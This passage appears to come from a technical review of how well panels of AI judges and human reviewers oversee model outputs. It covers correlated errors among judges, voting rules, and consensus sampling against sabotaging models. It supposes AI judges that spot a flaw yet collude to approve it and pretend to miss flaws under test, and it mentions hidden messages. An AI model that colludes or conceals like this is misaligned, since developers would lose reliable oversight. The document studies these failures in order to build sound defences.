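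McDonnell and colleagues therefore added a separate flag for records that both classifiers call normal but with low confidence. Suppose one gives "normal" a probability of 0.6 and the other 0.8. Counting votes shows no disagreement, but the average probability of an attack is still 30%. The system measures this uncertainty with the entropy of the averaged probabilities and sends the record to an analyst if the entropy exceeds a threshold.

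The flag selected 5,590 records, or 6.8% of the total. Based on the reported rates, analysts who made no mistakes would catch about 390 dangerous errors, about one for every 14 records they reviewed. The flag does not select records that both classifiers wrongly rate as low or medium severity, which account for nearly 1,200 of the 1,625 dangerous errors under agreement. A similar flag for AI judges could select outputs that every judge passes with a score just above the passing threshold, but it would miss outputs that all of them confidently pass by mistake.

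Improving one classifier made the system's dangerous errors more common. Enlarging that classifier, a random forest, raised its accuracy from 80.3% to 80.7%, but disagreement fell from 15.3% to 13.8% of records, and dangerous errors rose from 1.83% to 2.18%. The researchers reduced the number of input features at the same time, so the forest's size may not be the only cause.

Replacing the nearest-neighbour method with a support vector machine, another standard classifier, had opposite effects on two datasets. On network traffic, disagreement rose to 23.1% and dangerous errors fell by 0.64 percentage points. On hospital records used to predict readmission, disagreement fell from 45.0% to 21.4% and dangerous errors rose by 3.1 points. McDonnell and colleagues conclude that developers should measure how often two models make the same errors before pairing them, because models that use different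 methods can still make the same mistakes.

### A mistake or an ambiguous question?

A human label resolves a disagreement between models only if the question has a clear answer. Two AI judges may disagree about a response on picking locks because one misread it or because the guidelines don't cover the case. A human label can correct a misreading, but a gap in the guidelines requires a decision about the guidelines themselves.

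If members give probabilities, a standard calculation separates the two. The entropy H of their average prediction p̄ splits into

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ H(p_m) + D,

where M is the number of members. The first term is the uncertainty that the members express individually, and D is their disagreement. In the example with the video clips, the average prediction is 0.5 in both cases, with an entropy of 0.69. When all three members give 0.5, D is zero and the question looks ambiguous to each of them. When they give 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, D is 0.25, so part of the uncertainty comes from members that contradict each other.

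For this to work, members have to give probabilities near 0.5 where people are evenly divided. In *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, Singh and Pakrashi (2026) trained eight image classifiers from three families and tested this on two datasets of images that several people had labelled. CIFAR-10H has about 50 labels for each photograph of an animal or vehicle, and FER+ has up to ten labels for the facial expression in each picture.

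| Who was divided | CIFAR-10H | FER+ |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 33.1% | 22.8% |
| Only the annotators | 50.4% | 33.5% |
| Only the models | 2.6% | 5.2% |
| Both | 13.9% | 38.5% |

On half of the CIFAR-10H photographs, all eight models chose the same class while the annotators were divided. A photograph counts as divided if even one of about 50 annotators dissented, and some of those labels may have been slips. Most of the models chose the wrong class on only 8 of these 5,044 photographs. On FER+, most were wrong on 103 of 1,195 pictures (9%), taking the annotators' most common answer as correct.

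So when the models all agreed, the image was far more often ambiguous than misclassified. Disagreement among the models did help to identify errors on FER+, where most of the models were wrong on 36% of the images on which the models disagreed among themselves and the annotators did too. Singh and Pakrashi trained the models on a single label for each image, so the models got no direct information about how often people disagree. An AI judge trained on majority verdicts would also lack that information.

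The models' average entropy correlated somewhat better with the spread of human labels (0.57 on FER+ and 0.36 on CIFAR-10H) than the spread of their votes did (0.42 and 0.32). Singh and Pakrashi conclude that developers need test sets with several human labels per item before they rely on such measures. These results come from image recognition and may not carry over to judging the safety of text, but a test of AI judges could use the same design.

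The data also suggest asking several people rather than one. Annotators were divided on 85% of the CIFAR-10H photographs and 88% of the FER+ pictures on which the models disagreed, compared with 64% and 72% of all images. A developer who sent such a case to one person would often get one vote from a divided group and mistake it for the answer. Asking several people separately costs more, but if they agree, the developer can treat the case as a model error. If they split, another label won't help much, and the developer has to clarify the question or decide how the system should handle such cases.

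### Who is right when humans and models differ

Passing a case to a human also assumes that the human is more likely to be right. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on safety judgements. Its 3,957 questions come with reference answers from eight datasets and cover tasks such as detecting lies by a model, spotting unsafe plans and checking facts. Three people answered each question without help, and their most common answer counted as the human verdict. The table compares this verdict with the answer from Sonnet, an Anthropic language model.

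| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Humans right | 49.8% (about 1,970) | 12.7% (about 500) |
| Humans wrong | 15.5% (about 610) | 22.0% (about 870) |

When exactly one side was right, the humans were right 45% of the time against Sonnet and 48% against Google's Gemini. Disagreement between humans and a model is therefore a good reason to look again, but not to assume that the humans are correct. On 22% of the questions both sides were wrong, so choosing between their answers could not have helped.

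Humans still complemented Sonnet better than a second model did. The correlation between human errors and a model's errors was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet's and Gemini's. With a perfect method of choosing between their answers, humans and one model together would have been right on 78% to 79% of the test questions, and the two models on 75%.

The balance varied by task, with humans correcting relatively many model errors on questions about deception and models correcting relatively many human errors on questions about bias. The raters came from an online platform and weren't safety specialists. The figures describe hard cases rather than everyday ones, because the researchers chose datasets on which models still made many mistakes. They rejected a dataset on hidden backdoors in code because the model they tried was already right 95.8% of the time.

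In practice, nobody has the perfect method of choosing between the humans and the model. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, calibration and pairing of humans with a model. Even with the best rule for each combination, picked after seeing the test results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the humans or the model alone, whichever was better. Sonnet's stated confidence was higher on a right answer than on a wrong one 73% of the time. Agreement among the three human raters was higher on the right answer only 64% of the time, so a split between reviewers is also a weak sign of error.

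What reviewers see also matters. In one version of the test, raters saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, in random order and with short reasons. Compared with raters who had no help, their accuracy was lower on questions Sonnet got wrong (20.6% versus 36.7%) and 7.3 points higher on questions it got right. Different people took part in each version, and random assignment was not confirmed, so the presentation may not explain the whole difference.

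Accuracy on unsafe plans was also lower with this help, at 81.2% instead of 89.7%. When Sonnet's first choice was wrong but another candidate was right, raters seldom found the right one. In such cases on the lie-detection questions, only 11% of raters who chose a listed candidate picked correctly. A reviewer who sees the models' answers may therefore repeat the error that the review should catch. Shi and colleagues suggest asking for a human judgement before showing any advice, or giving reviewers evidence without the model's verdict.

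## Agreement among AI systems as evidence

A system that sends only disputed outputs to a reviewer accepts the rest because its judges agree about them. The value of that agreement as evidence depends on how often the judges agree on a wrong answer.

### The premises of the jury theorem

Condorcet's theorem applies to questions with two possible answers and rests on two premises. Each voter must be right more often than not, and the votes must be independent given the truth, meaning that once the right answer is known, one voter's mistake makes another's no more or less likely. The qualification "given the truth" is needed because voters who are usually right will usually agree, even if their errors are independent.

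Under these premises, the majority of nine voters who are each right 70% of the time is right 90.1% of the time. If both answers are equally likely beforehand, the odds that a unanimous verdict is right are (0.7/0.3)⁹ to 1, or about 2,050 to 1.

Both premises can fail even if the voters have no contact with each other, because some questions are harder than others. Suppose half the questions are hard, and each of nine judges is right 95% of the time on easy questions and 45% of the time on hard ones. Each judge is then right 70% of the time overall. The majority is almost always right on the easy questions but only 38% of the time on the hard ones, because majority voting lowers accuracy when each voter is more often wrong than right. Its overall accuracy is 68.9%, slightly below that of a single judge. One judge's mistake suggests that the question is hard, so the other judges are more likely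 to be wrong too.

A panel may judge ordinary outputs well and still be mostly wrong about the outputs that matter most, which are those a policy has learned to produce because they score well. A good average record therefore doesn't establish the first premise for those outputs.

### How often two models share a mistake

Two models can agree simply because both are correct. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) therefore measured how often pairs of models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. It used published answers from two leaderboards, Stanford's HELM and one run by Hugging Face. The last three rows of the table give the estimated change in this rate, in percentage points, for pairs with the stated feature.

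| | HELM | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Same wrong answer when both err | 60.0% | 42.3% |
| Expected if models picked wrong answers at random | 33.3% | 12.7% |
| Same developer | +2.2 | +6.6 |
| Same architecture | no data | +7.6 |
| Both one standard deviation more accurate than average | +13.5 | +5.0 |

On HELM, how often two models shared wrong answers depended far more on their accuracy than on who developed them. Two accurate models from rival companies shared more wrong answers than two mediocre models from the same company. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models.

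Random choice is a weak baseline, however, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. If 70% of errors on a question go to one wrong option and 15% to each of two others, two models that err independently will agree 53.5% of the time when both are wrong. Some of the agreement above chance may therefore come from the questions rather than from anything the models have in common.

Kim's group also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, which is closer to what an AI judge does, and compared the results with the researchers' own ratings. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the deviations from the human ratings correlated at about 0.65.

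### Similar models get higher marks

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure similarity in a way that allows for accuracy:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp)/(1 − c_exp).

Here c_obs is the chance that two models give the same answer to a question if each draws its answer from its own probabilities. The chance agreement c_exp is what two independent models with the same accuracy would reach if they spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. With K options per question, and with a₁ and a₂ as the average probabilities that the models give to the right answer, it is

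c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(K − 1).

Suppose two models agree on 82% of questions with four options. If both are right 90% of the time, c_exp is 0.813 and κ is only 0.04, so they are practically independent. If both are right 70% of the time, c_exp is 0.52 and κ is 0.63, which means they share many mistakes.

Goel and colleagues then tested whether judges favor models that resemble them. Nine language models judged free-text answers by 39 models to 8,707 difficult exam questions, without seeing the correct answers. The researchers measured similarity between judges and models on multiple-choice versions of the same questions. Every judge tended to give higher marks to models more similar to it, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accurate models are often similar to each other, which accounts for part of this, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled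 for accuracy. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model was right more often on the multiple-choice versions, by 51% to 41%.

A judge without the correct answer has to rely on its own, so it approves mistakes it would have made. Kim and colleagues saw the same effect when they graded models by another model's answers. Each judge overrated models weaker than itself and underrated stronger ones, because it could not recognize a right answer to a question it got wrong. Keeping a policy off the panel that judges it is therefore not enough if the panel's models make similar errors.

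The similarity also grows with capability. Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in the same group. More accurate groups had higher κ on both benchmarks, and the trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. Harder questions increased similarity only slightly, so difficulty explains little of the trend. These results are correlations from multiple-choice tests. Goel and colleagues note that proving a cause would require making a model less similar without making it worse, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably.

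### Nine judges against independent voters

Kohli measured how such shared errors affect a panel's verdicts. The nine judges, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each labelled 1,000 items from each of three datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, a judge decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it picks the more plausible of two explanations. About 100 people had labelled each item, and their most common label counted as correct.

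| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the panel's majority | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% |
| Accuracy of the best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% |
| Majority accuracy expected from independent votes | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% |
| Effective number of votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 |
| Effective votes in a simulated human panel | 5.79 | 4.78 | 4.03 |

Kohli predicted the accuracy of independent votes by simulating judges with the same error patterns, separately for groups of items on which people agreed more or less. Differences in difficulty between the groups explained only 6.8% of the shortfall in accuracy on MNLI with three groups, and 13.5% with ten. But the groups reflect what people found hard, so an item that is easy for people and hard for language models would still count as evidence of dependence between the judges.

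In the MNLI results, the panel's unanimous verdicts were 90.9% accurate, so 29 of the 319 were wrong. On the 681 disputed items, the majority was right only 63.1% of the time, which brings the panel's total to about 280 errors. A perfect reviewer who checked every disputed item would have removed about 90% of those errors, but would have had to check more than two thirds of all items.

Kohli tried to make the judges more independent. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and adding randomness to the answers left the effective number of votes between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 1.94. On RewardBench, the effective number of votes was 1.99, and the panel was 92.7% accurate, compared with 95.5% for the best judge.

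Choosing judges from different companies did little to make their votes more independent. Each of the three most correlated pairs combined judges from different families. Claude and Gemini had the highest correlation, 0.60, compared with about 0.44 for two models from the same developer. A panel of the best judge from each of the seven families had 1.93 effective votes. Among the methods of weighting votes that worked consistently, none closed more than 11% of the gap to independence, even with access to the correct answers.

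A much larger panel does no better. Li, Yu and Li (*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, 2026) tested 32 judges on the same three tasks and found that they amounted to 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes. Choosing members with their overlap in mind helped somewhat. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two members, which raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points and a measure of how varied the judges' errors were by 25% to 56%. The judges they removed ranked among the six most accurate, and the replacements ranked 15th or lower, so the gain came from dropping strong judges that duplicated each other. Choosing replacements this way requires labelled examples.

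### Are people more independent?

People appear about twice as independent as language models in Kohli's results, but Kohli simulated the ten human voters by drawing labels at random from the roughly 100 labels for each item. The correct answers also came from the majority of those same labels, so a misconception that most people share would count as correct. Because the comparison misses these shared human errors but still counts errors that models share, it may overstate how independent people are.

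Forecasts can be checked against events. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. At that correlation, three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent votes. Earlier research on human forecasters typically found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, at which three people would be equivalent to between 1.9 and 2.5 independent votes. Those people did not answer the same 568 questions, so the size of the difference between humans and models is uncertain.

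### When every judge fails at once

A correlation describes two judges at a time. A unanimity rule depends on how often the entire panel is wrong, and Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, shows that error rates and pairwise correlations cannot determine this for three or more models. In a constructed example, two panels of three judges, X and Y, give pass-or-fail verdicts on 100 outputs:

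| Judges who are wrong | Outputs in panel X | Outputs in panel Y |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 56 |
| One | 12 | 36 |
| Two | 24 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 8 |

In both panels, each judge is wrong on 20 outputs, each pair of judges is wrong together on 8, and the correlation between any two judges' errors is 0.25. Both panels are unanimous on 64 outputs and split on 36. Panel X is never unanimously wrong, but its majority is wrong on 24 of the split outputs. Panel Y's majority is wrong on only 8 outputs, but it is unanimous on all 8, so one in eight of its unanimous verdicts is wrong. Panel Y is therefore better for majority voting, and panel X is better for treating unanimity as a sign of safety. Any measure of pairwise agreement gives the same result for both panels, so it would not reveal this difference.

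Chen describes one way in which joint failures like panel Y's arise. A share π of questions defeats every model, and on the remaining questions each model errs independently with probability α. The chance that all m models fail is then

π + (1 − π)α^m.

With π at 5% and α at 20%, it is 5.8% for three models and 5.0% for nine. Adding more models can't bring it below 5%.

To look for such questions, Chen gave 330 competition math problems to 67 models from 21 developers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 67 failed on 17 problems, or 5.2% (95% interval 3.0 to 8.1). A Gaussian copula, a standard statistical model that captures dependence only through pairwise correlations, predicted 2.3%. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) uses this kind of model to describe the joint errors of language models, so it may underestimate how often they all fail. But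 with only 17 such problems, a few mistakes in the answer key would noticeably reduce the gap between the observed and predicted rates.

The form of the question also affects how often all models fail together. For each of 130 multiple-choice science questions from GPQA-Diamond, at least one of 52 models answered correctly. When Chen removed the answer options and had five AI judges grade the free-text answers, every model failed on 10 of 79 questions. With four options and dozens of models, at least one model will probably guess correctly. A lucky guess is even more likely with a pass-or-fail verdict, so a large panel of AI judges may seldom be unanimously wrong, even about outputs that fool most of its members.

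### Recent judges, rubrics and legal questions

In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested whether AI judges that work differently make different errors. They compared three language models that can reason before they answer (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) with two decision models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers and write no text. All five judged the same 5,003 pairs of a text and a written criterion, which people had also rated. On all seven sets with graded scales, the judges agreed more with each other than with the human ratings.

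Rao and Callison-Burch then checked the three language models' verdicts on each decision model's 12 most confident errors from each of these seven sets, 84 per model. The language models repeated Jev's wrong answer in 96.0% of the verdicts and the Decider's in 86.5%. Independent errors would have produced about 50% and 48%, based on how often each language model gave the same wrong answer in other cases with the same criterion and human rating. More expensive models from the same three vendors also repeated most of the errors.

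Some of these "errors" may be reasonable verdicts. Jev made 72 confident errors on cases that several people had rated, and the raters were split on 62 of them. The judges may also have lacked information that the human raters had. On a set of essays by English learners, people gave levels 4 and 5 to 36.3% of the cases, while Jev and the three language models each gave them to at most 4.2%. Rao and Callison-Burch suspect that the raters followed conventions that the written criteria left out. If so, the judges agreed partly because they all had the same incomplete instructions.

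In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. When models answered incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. If the models had had the same individual accuracies but made independent errors, the majority would have been right about 98% of the time.

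Unanimity was a more reliable sign of a correct answer here than in Kohli's test. All 15 models were right on 95 questions and all were wrong on 5, so a unanimous answer was right at least 95% of the time. Some failures came from faults in the questions rather than misconceptions about law. Of the ten hardest questions, one had an inconsistent answer option and two depended on a document the models had not received.

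Manrique and colleagues also grouped the models by how often they gave the same answer, and the groups matched capability rather than vendor. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, was closer to Gemini 3.1 Pro than to Claude Sonnet 4.5. This doesn't establish that strong models share errors, because raw agreement rises with accuracy. Two independent models as accurate as Opus and Gemini would agree on about 79% of the questions, while two as accurate as the weakest pair would agree on only about 40%. Separating shared knowledge from shared mistakes would require a measure like that of Goel and colleagues.

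### Why panels can still be worth using

Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) made an influential early case for panels in *Replacing Judges with Juries*. They replaced GPT-4, then the usual judge, with three smaller models: Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. The judges decided whether an answer matched a reference answer. The table shows their agreement with human verdicts on three sets of questions, measured by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

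| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Best member of the panel | 0.749 | 0.902 | 0.873 |
| Panel of three | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on all three datasets and cost less than a seventh as much. It scored at most 0.014 higher than its own best member, and slightly lower on HotpotQA. GPT-4's low scores were partly due to the prompt. When Verga and colleagues told it not to overthink, its score on Natural Questions rose from 0.627 to 0.725.

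These results are compatible with Kohli's because the two studies compare panels with different things. Verga and colleagues mainly asked whether a panel beats a particular judge that a developer might otherwise use. Kohli asked whether a panel beats its best member and how far it falls short of independent voters. In Kohli's MNLI data, the panel was right 72.0% of the time, while its nine judges averaged 67.5%, so the panel was clearly better than a typical judge even with only about two effective votes.

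Without labelled data, a developer often doesn't know which judge is best. GPT-4 had the strongest reputation of the four models in the 2024 study but was the weakest judge on two of the three sets. A panel protects against choosing a weak judge and dilutes each judge's preferences. Verga and colleagues compared the accuracy scores that judges gave various models with the scores that people gave them. The differences had a standard deviation of 2.2 points for the panel and 6.1 points for GPT-3.5 alone.

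This protection works best when the ensemble's members are about equally good. Chen formed all 455 groups of three from 15 models and found that a majority vote was on average 10 percentage points less accurate than the group's best member on a hard benchmark, and 2 points less accurate on easier ones. Among models of similar accuracy, three different models beat three answers from the best model by an average of 2.7 points. Errors correlated at 0.42 between the different models and at 0.80 between repeated answers from one model.

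### Judgements of harm and deception

Most of these figures come from language inference, exam questions and grading, and errors about safety may overlap more or less than errors on those tasks. Li and colleagues measured overlap on harmful content, using 32 judges that labelled 1,000 online comments as toxic or not. They compared each judge's labels with the distribution of human labels, and found that the judges' deviations from it were as varied as those of 2.84 randomly drawn human labels. Panels of 32 had scored 4.2 to 6.5 on the same measure for language inference, so the judges' deviations were less varied on toxicity. The toxicity panel used different models, so the task may not be the only reason for the difference.

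This number is not an effective number of votes, since the panels that scored 4.2 to 6.5 on language inference had only about two. Li and colleagues prove that errors can become more varied while the panel's average moves further from human opinion, so variety alone does not measure reliability.

On the hard safety questions that Shi and colleagues used, Sonnet's and Gemini's errors had a correlation of 0.60, so the two models together count as only 1.25 independent votes. The correlation could be different on everyday outputs.

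Because harmful outputs are usually rare, a panel's unanimous verdicts can be highly accurate even when every judge misses a large share of the harmful outputs. Suppose 100 of 10,000 outputs are harmful, and a panel unanimously passes 9,500 harmless outputs and 20 harmful ones. Its unanimous passes are right 99.8% of the time, yet they include one in five harmful outputs. A developer who wants to rely on agreement should therefore measure how many known harmful outputs every judge passes, as well as how often unanimous verdicts are right.

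### Truth, common training or coordination

If three AI judges all approve a computer program, it is impossible to tell from the votes alone why they agree. The program may be sound. The judges may all have learned from the same public code that a certain flaw is harmless. Or each judge may detect the flaw but approve the program anyway, because it aims to get the program released and predicts that the others will approve it too.

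An external check, such as running the program against a test that exposes the flaw, can show whether the judges are right, but not why they are wrong when they are. Researchers can look for signs that common training is responsible by checking whether errors overlap more among models with the same developer, architecture or training data. Kim and colleagues found such overlap, and Rao and Callison-Burch point to a specific way that judges could come to share errors. The training code released for Perplexity's Decider uses a model from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 series to label some of its examples, and another model from that series was one of the judges that repeated the Decider's errors. But neither study changed a model's training to see whether the shared errors disappeared.

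To test for deliberate coordination, a developer would need to change conditions unrelated to the quality of the output. They could hide who wrote the program, cut off communication between the judges, or present the same code as an exam question about security flaws. A judge with a misconception should miss the flaw every time. If a judge recognizes the flaw in the exam but approves the program, it is either concealing something or very sensitive to wording, and repeating the test with different wordings could help to tell which. Consistent answers are less informative, because a judge that recognizes the test may keep pretending to miss the flaw.

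The judges in the panel experiments could have made the same errors without coordinating. They answered separately and had no apparent reason to coordinate on whether one sentence follows from another. Goel and colleagues raise the possibility that similar models could scheme together more easily, but they did not test it.

For the same reason, a low error correlation on ordinary questions would be poor evidence against coordination. In Chen's formula, coordinated approval would act like π, the share of questions on which every model fails. If judges coordinated only on rare outputs that served a common goal, π could be zero on the developer's test set and high on those outputs. Adding more judges that shared the goal would not lower π.

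## Choosing a decision rule when both diversity and agreement are needed

A developer who uses a panel of judges must decide whether blocking an output takes one flag, flags from a majority, or flags from every judge. Requiring only one flag gives disagreement the most influence, because a single dissenter can stop an output. Requiring unanimity means treating a flag as credible only when all the judges agree.

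### Three rules on a million outputs

In a hypothetical example, three AI judges screen a million outputs, of which 1,000 are harmful. Each judge catches 90% of the harmful outputs and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones, and their errors are independent. The probability that all three miss a given harmful output is 0.1³ = 0.001, and the probability that at least one wrongly flags a given harmless output is 1 − 0.95³ ≈ 0.143. The other figures are calculated the same way.

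| Rule | Harmful outputs missed | False alarms | Blocked outputs that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge alone | 100 | 49,950 | 1.8% |
| One flag blocks | 1 | about 142,500 | 0.7% |
| A majority blocks | 28 | about 7,200 | 12% |
| All three must flag | 271 | about 125 | 85% |

Only the majority rule beats a single judge on both kinds of error. Whether it is the best choice depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. Requiring a majority instead of one flag avoids about 135,000 false alarms but lets 27 more harmful outputs through, so the one-flag rule is better only if a miss is at least 5,000 times as bad as a false alarm. Requiring all three flags is better than requiring a majority only if a miss is less than about 29 times as bad as a false alarm.

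The choice of rule can also depend on what the ensemble is for. *The Text Beside the Image* (Maier et al., 2026) combines 15 detectors that look for personal identifiers in text. Its permissive rule removes whatever any detector finds, and its precise rule requires 8 of the 15 to agree. For measuring leaks, where one missed name matters, the paper recommends acting on any single detection from a fixed set of 13. That set leaves out two large language models because they were 10 to 100 times slower and did not improve detection.

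The decision rule also affects an evaluation's reported results. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) compares five rules on the votes of the same three judges. One rule gives a response the desirable label, such as refusal of a harmful request, if any judge does, and the undesirable label only if all three do. On models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, this rule made a safety patch look more effective than majority voting did, so the paper reports majority results.

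Developers can also adjust how readily each judge flags an output. Suppose each judge's scores follow normal distributions with equal spread for harmful and harmless outputs. If the developer kept the one-flag rule and made every judge flag less readily until false alarms fell to 7,200, the panel would miss about 95 harmful outputs. Majority voting with the original judges produces the same number of false alarms but misses 28 harmful outputs.

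### Shared blind spots

Now suppose all three judges miss the same 5% of 1,000 harmful outputs, perhaps because those outputs are in a code that none of the judges can read. If each judge still catches 90% overall, it catches 900 of the other 950, or 94.7%.

| Rule | Missed, independent errors | Missed, shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| One flag blocks | 1 | 50 |
| A majority blocks | 28 | 58 |
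| All three must flag | 271 | 192 |

The one-flag rule loses nearly all of its advantage over the majority rule. Unanimity improves because the judges now make more of their mistakes on the same outputs. No vote threshold can catch the 50 outputs that no judge flags.

A blind spot of this size is realistic. In Kohli's main test, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when less than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. These shared errors also help explain why smarter weighting of the votes recovered so little of the lost accuracy.

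Under the one-flag rule, adding a fourth judge with the same error rates as the others, and errors independent of theirs, would cut misses from 50 to 5 and raise false alarms to about 185,300. But if blocking takes two flags out of four, the new judge alone can't block an output in the blind spot, and the panel still misses about 51. Developers who add judges for diversity therefore also need a rule that acts on a single flag, at least by sending the output to a reviewer.

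False alarms caused by individual error call for the opposite remedy, which is to require more flags. This cuts them from 142,500 to 125 without changing the judges. It stops working if the judges share false alarms too. If 1% of harmless outputs, such as questions about "killing" a computer process, trigger all three judges, a unanimous vote still produces about 10,000 false alarms. Reducing shared error requires more diverse judges or an external check, not a different vote threshold.

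In *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels*, Hu and Qu (2026) measured shared false alarms in a panel of six open-weight models from five families. The models judged items from six safety datasets, and the panel flagged an item if at least four models did. Judging alone, the average model flagged 36.4% of harmless items. The panel flagged 21.6%, but would have flagged only 8.6% if the models' errors had been independent. Shared errors therefore roughly halved the reduction in false alarms from voting.

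### Consensus sampling, step by step

Vote counting works on a finished output, while the consensus sampling method of Kalai and colleagues compares the models that could have written it. Consensus sampling needs no judge that can recognize harm, which matters for dangers that no inspection of the text would reveal, such as a hidden message.

The developer has k models and assumes that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which. For each prompt, the procedure runs as follows:

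1. Pick one of the k models at random and let it write an output y.
2. Compute the probability that each model gives to y, and sort these from lowest to highest.
3. Release y with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest values divided by the average of all k.
4. If y is rejected, start again. After R rejections, abstain.

If every model gives y the same probability, the ratio is 1 and the procedure always releases y. If only one model gives y a nonzero probability, and s is less than k, the s lowest values are all zero and the procedure never releases y.

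In a constructed case with three models and s = 2, models 1 and 2 are safe apart from a 1% chance of producing an unsafe output U. Model 3 is unsafe and produces U 90% of the time. A and B are good outputs.

| Output | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average of two lowest | Average of all | Chance of release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.333 | 60% |
| B | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.10 | 0.245 | 0.36 | 68% |
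| U | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.307 | 3% |

A model chosen at random would produce U 30.7% of the time. Consensus sampling drafts U just as often but rejects it 97% of the time, so a single round releases U with probability 0.307 × 0.033 = 0.01. The acceptance probability is the average of the two lowest probabilities the models give to U, divided by the average of all three, so multiplying it by the drafting probability leaves the average of the two lowest. That average can never exceed the average probability that the two safe models give to U, whatever probability model 3 gives it.

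The argument holds for any set of unsafe outputs, so the probability of releasing an unsafe output over R rounds is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. In this example, with R = 5, the upper limit is 5% and the actual probability is 2.1%.

The multiplier R is acceptable only if safe models are very unlikely to cause the harm in question. Kalai and colleagues expect this to be true of deliberate sabotage, which a safe model would hardly ever produce by chance, but less so of ordinary mistakes.

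### Why the safe models have to overlap

The averages in the "two lowest" column sum to Z, here 0.455, which is the chance that a round releases something. The procedure therefore abstains with probability (1 − Z)^R after R rounds, or 4.8% after five.

Suppose instead that the two safe models never write the same good output. Model 1 gives A a probability of 0.99, model 2 gives B 0.99, both still give U 0.01, and model 3 is unchanged. The average of the two lowest values is then 0 for A, 0.05 for B and 0.01 for U, so Z falls to 0.06. After five rounds the procedure abstains 73% of the time. It releases U 4.4% of the time, which is within the 5% limit, but U makes up one in six of the outputs it releases. The guarantee is per prompt, including prompts where the procedure abstains, so a user who sees only the released outputs faces a higher risk.

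More rounds would not help, because with R = 50 abstention drops to 4.5% but the procedure releases U about 16% of the time. In the first example, the safe models overlapped, so the procedure abstained at a similar rate with only 2.1% unsafe releases.

Kalai and colleagues define the overlap of a set of models as the sum, over all outputs, of the lowest probability any model assigns to that output. The overlap is 0.80 for the two safe models in the first example and 0.01 in the second. If more than half of the k models are safe and their overlap is Δ, then Z is at least Δ/s. For three models with two safe ones and an overlap of 0.2, the procedure abstains with probability at most 0.9^R, which first falls below 1% at R = 44 rounds.

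A safe majority is necessary because unsafe models can also block good outputs. If half or more of the models are unsafe, they can all give every good output zero probability. The s lowest values are then zero, so the procedure never releases a good output. With a safe majority, there are fewer than s unsafe models, so the s lowest values always include at least one from a safe model. The limit on risk holds without a safe majority, but the method may then be safe only because it refuses to answer.

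Diversity and agreement conflict here, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. Models trained by different groups with different methods are less likely to fail together, but they also overlap less, especially in long texts. Suppose two models make 100 independent choices between equally good wordings, and one picks the first wording 60% of the time while the other picks it 40% of the time. Their overlap is 0.80 for a single choice and about 0.04 for the whole text. A good language model may reduce this loss of overlap by continuing in whatever style a text began, but Kalai and colleagues cite experiments that found little overlap even between models trained in the same way.

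The test of the method used images in which an unsafe source had hidden a 20-digit number. On 30 prompts, the method released none of these images, and abstention fell from 37% with one round to zero with four. With so few prompts, the true rate of unsafe releases could be as high as 12%. The two safe sources were also the same image model, so they overlapped completely and the main difficulty, incomplete overlap, did not arise.

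For ordinary text, they propose steering the models towards a common style of answer. Several large models could give short hints to a small, trusted model that writes the output, and then check the result. They have not tested this. They also note that overlap is easier to achieve when there are few possible answers, and for a yes-or-no question, overlap is the same as agreement. This favors seeking consensus on a judge's verdict rather than on a full text.

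### A fallback instead of abstention

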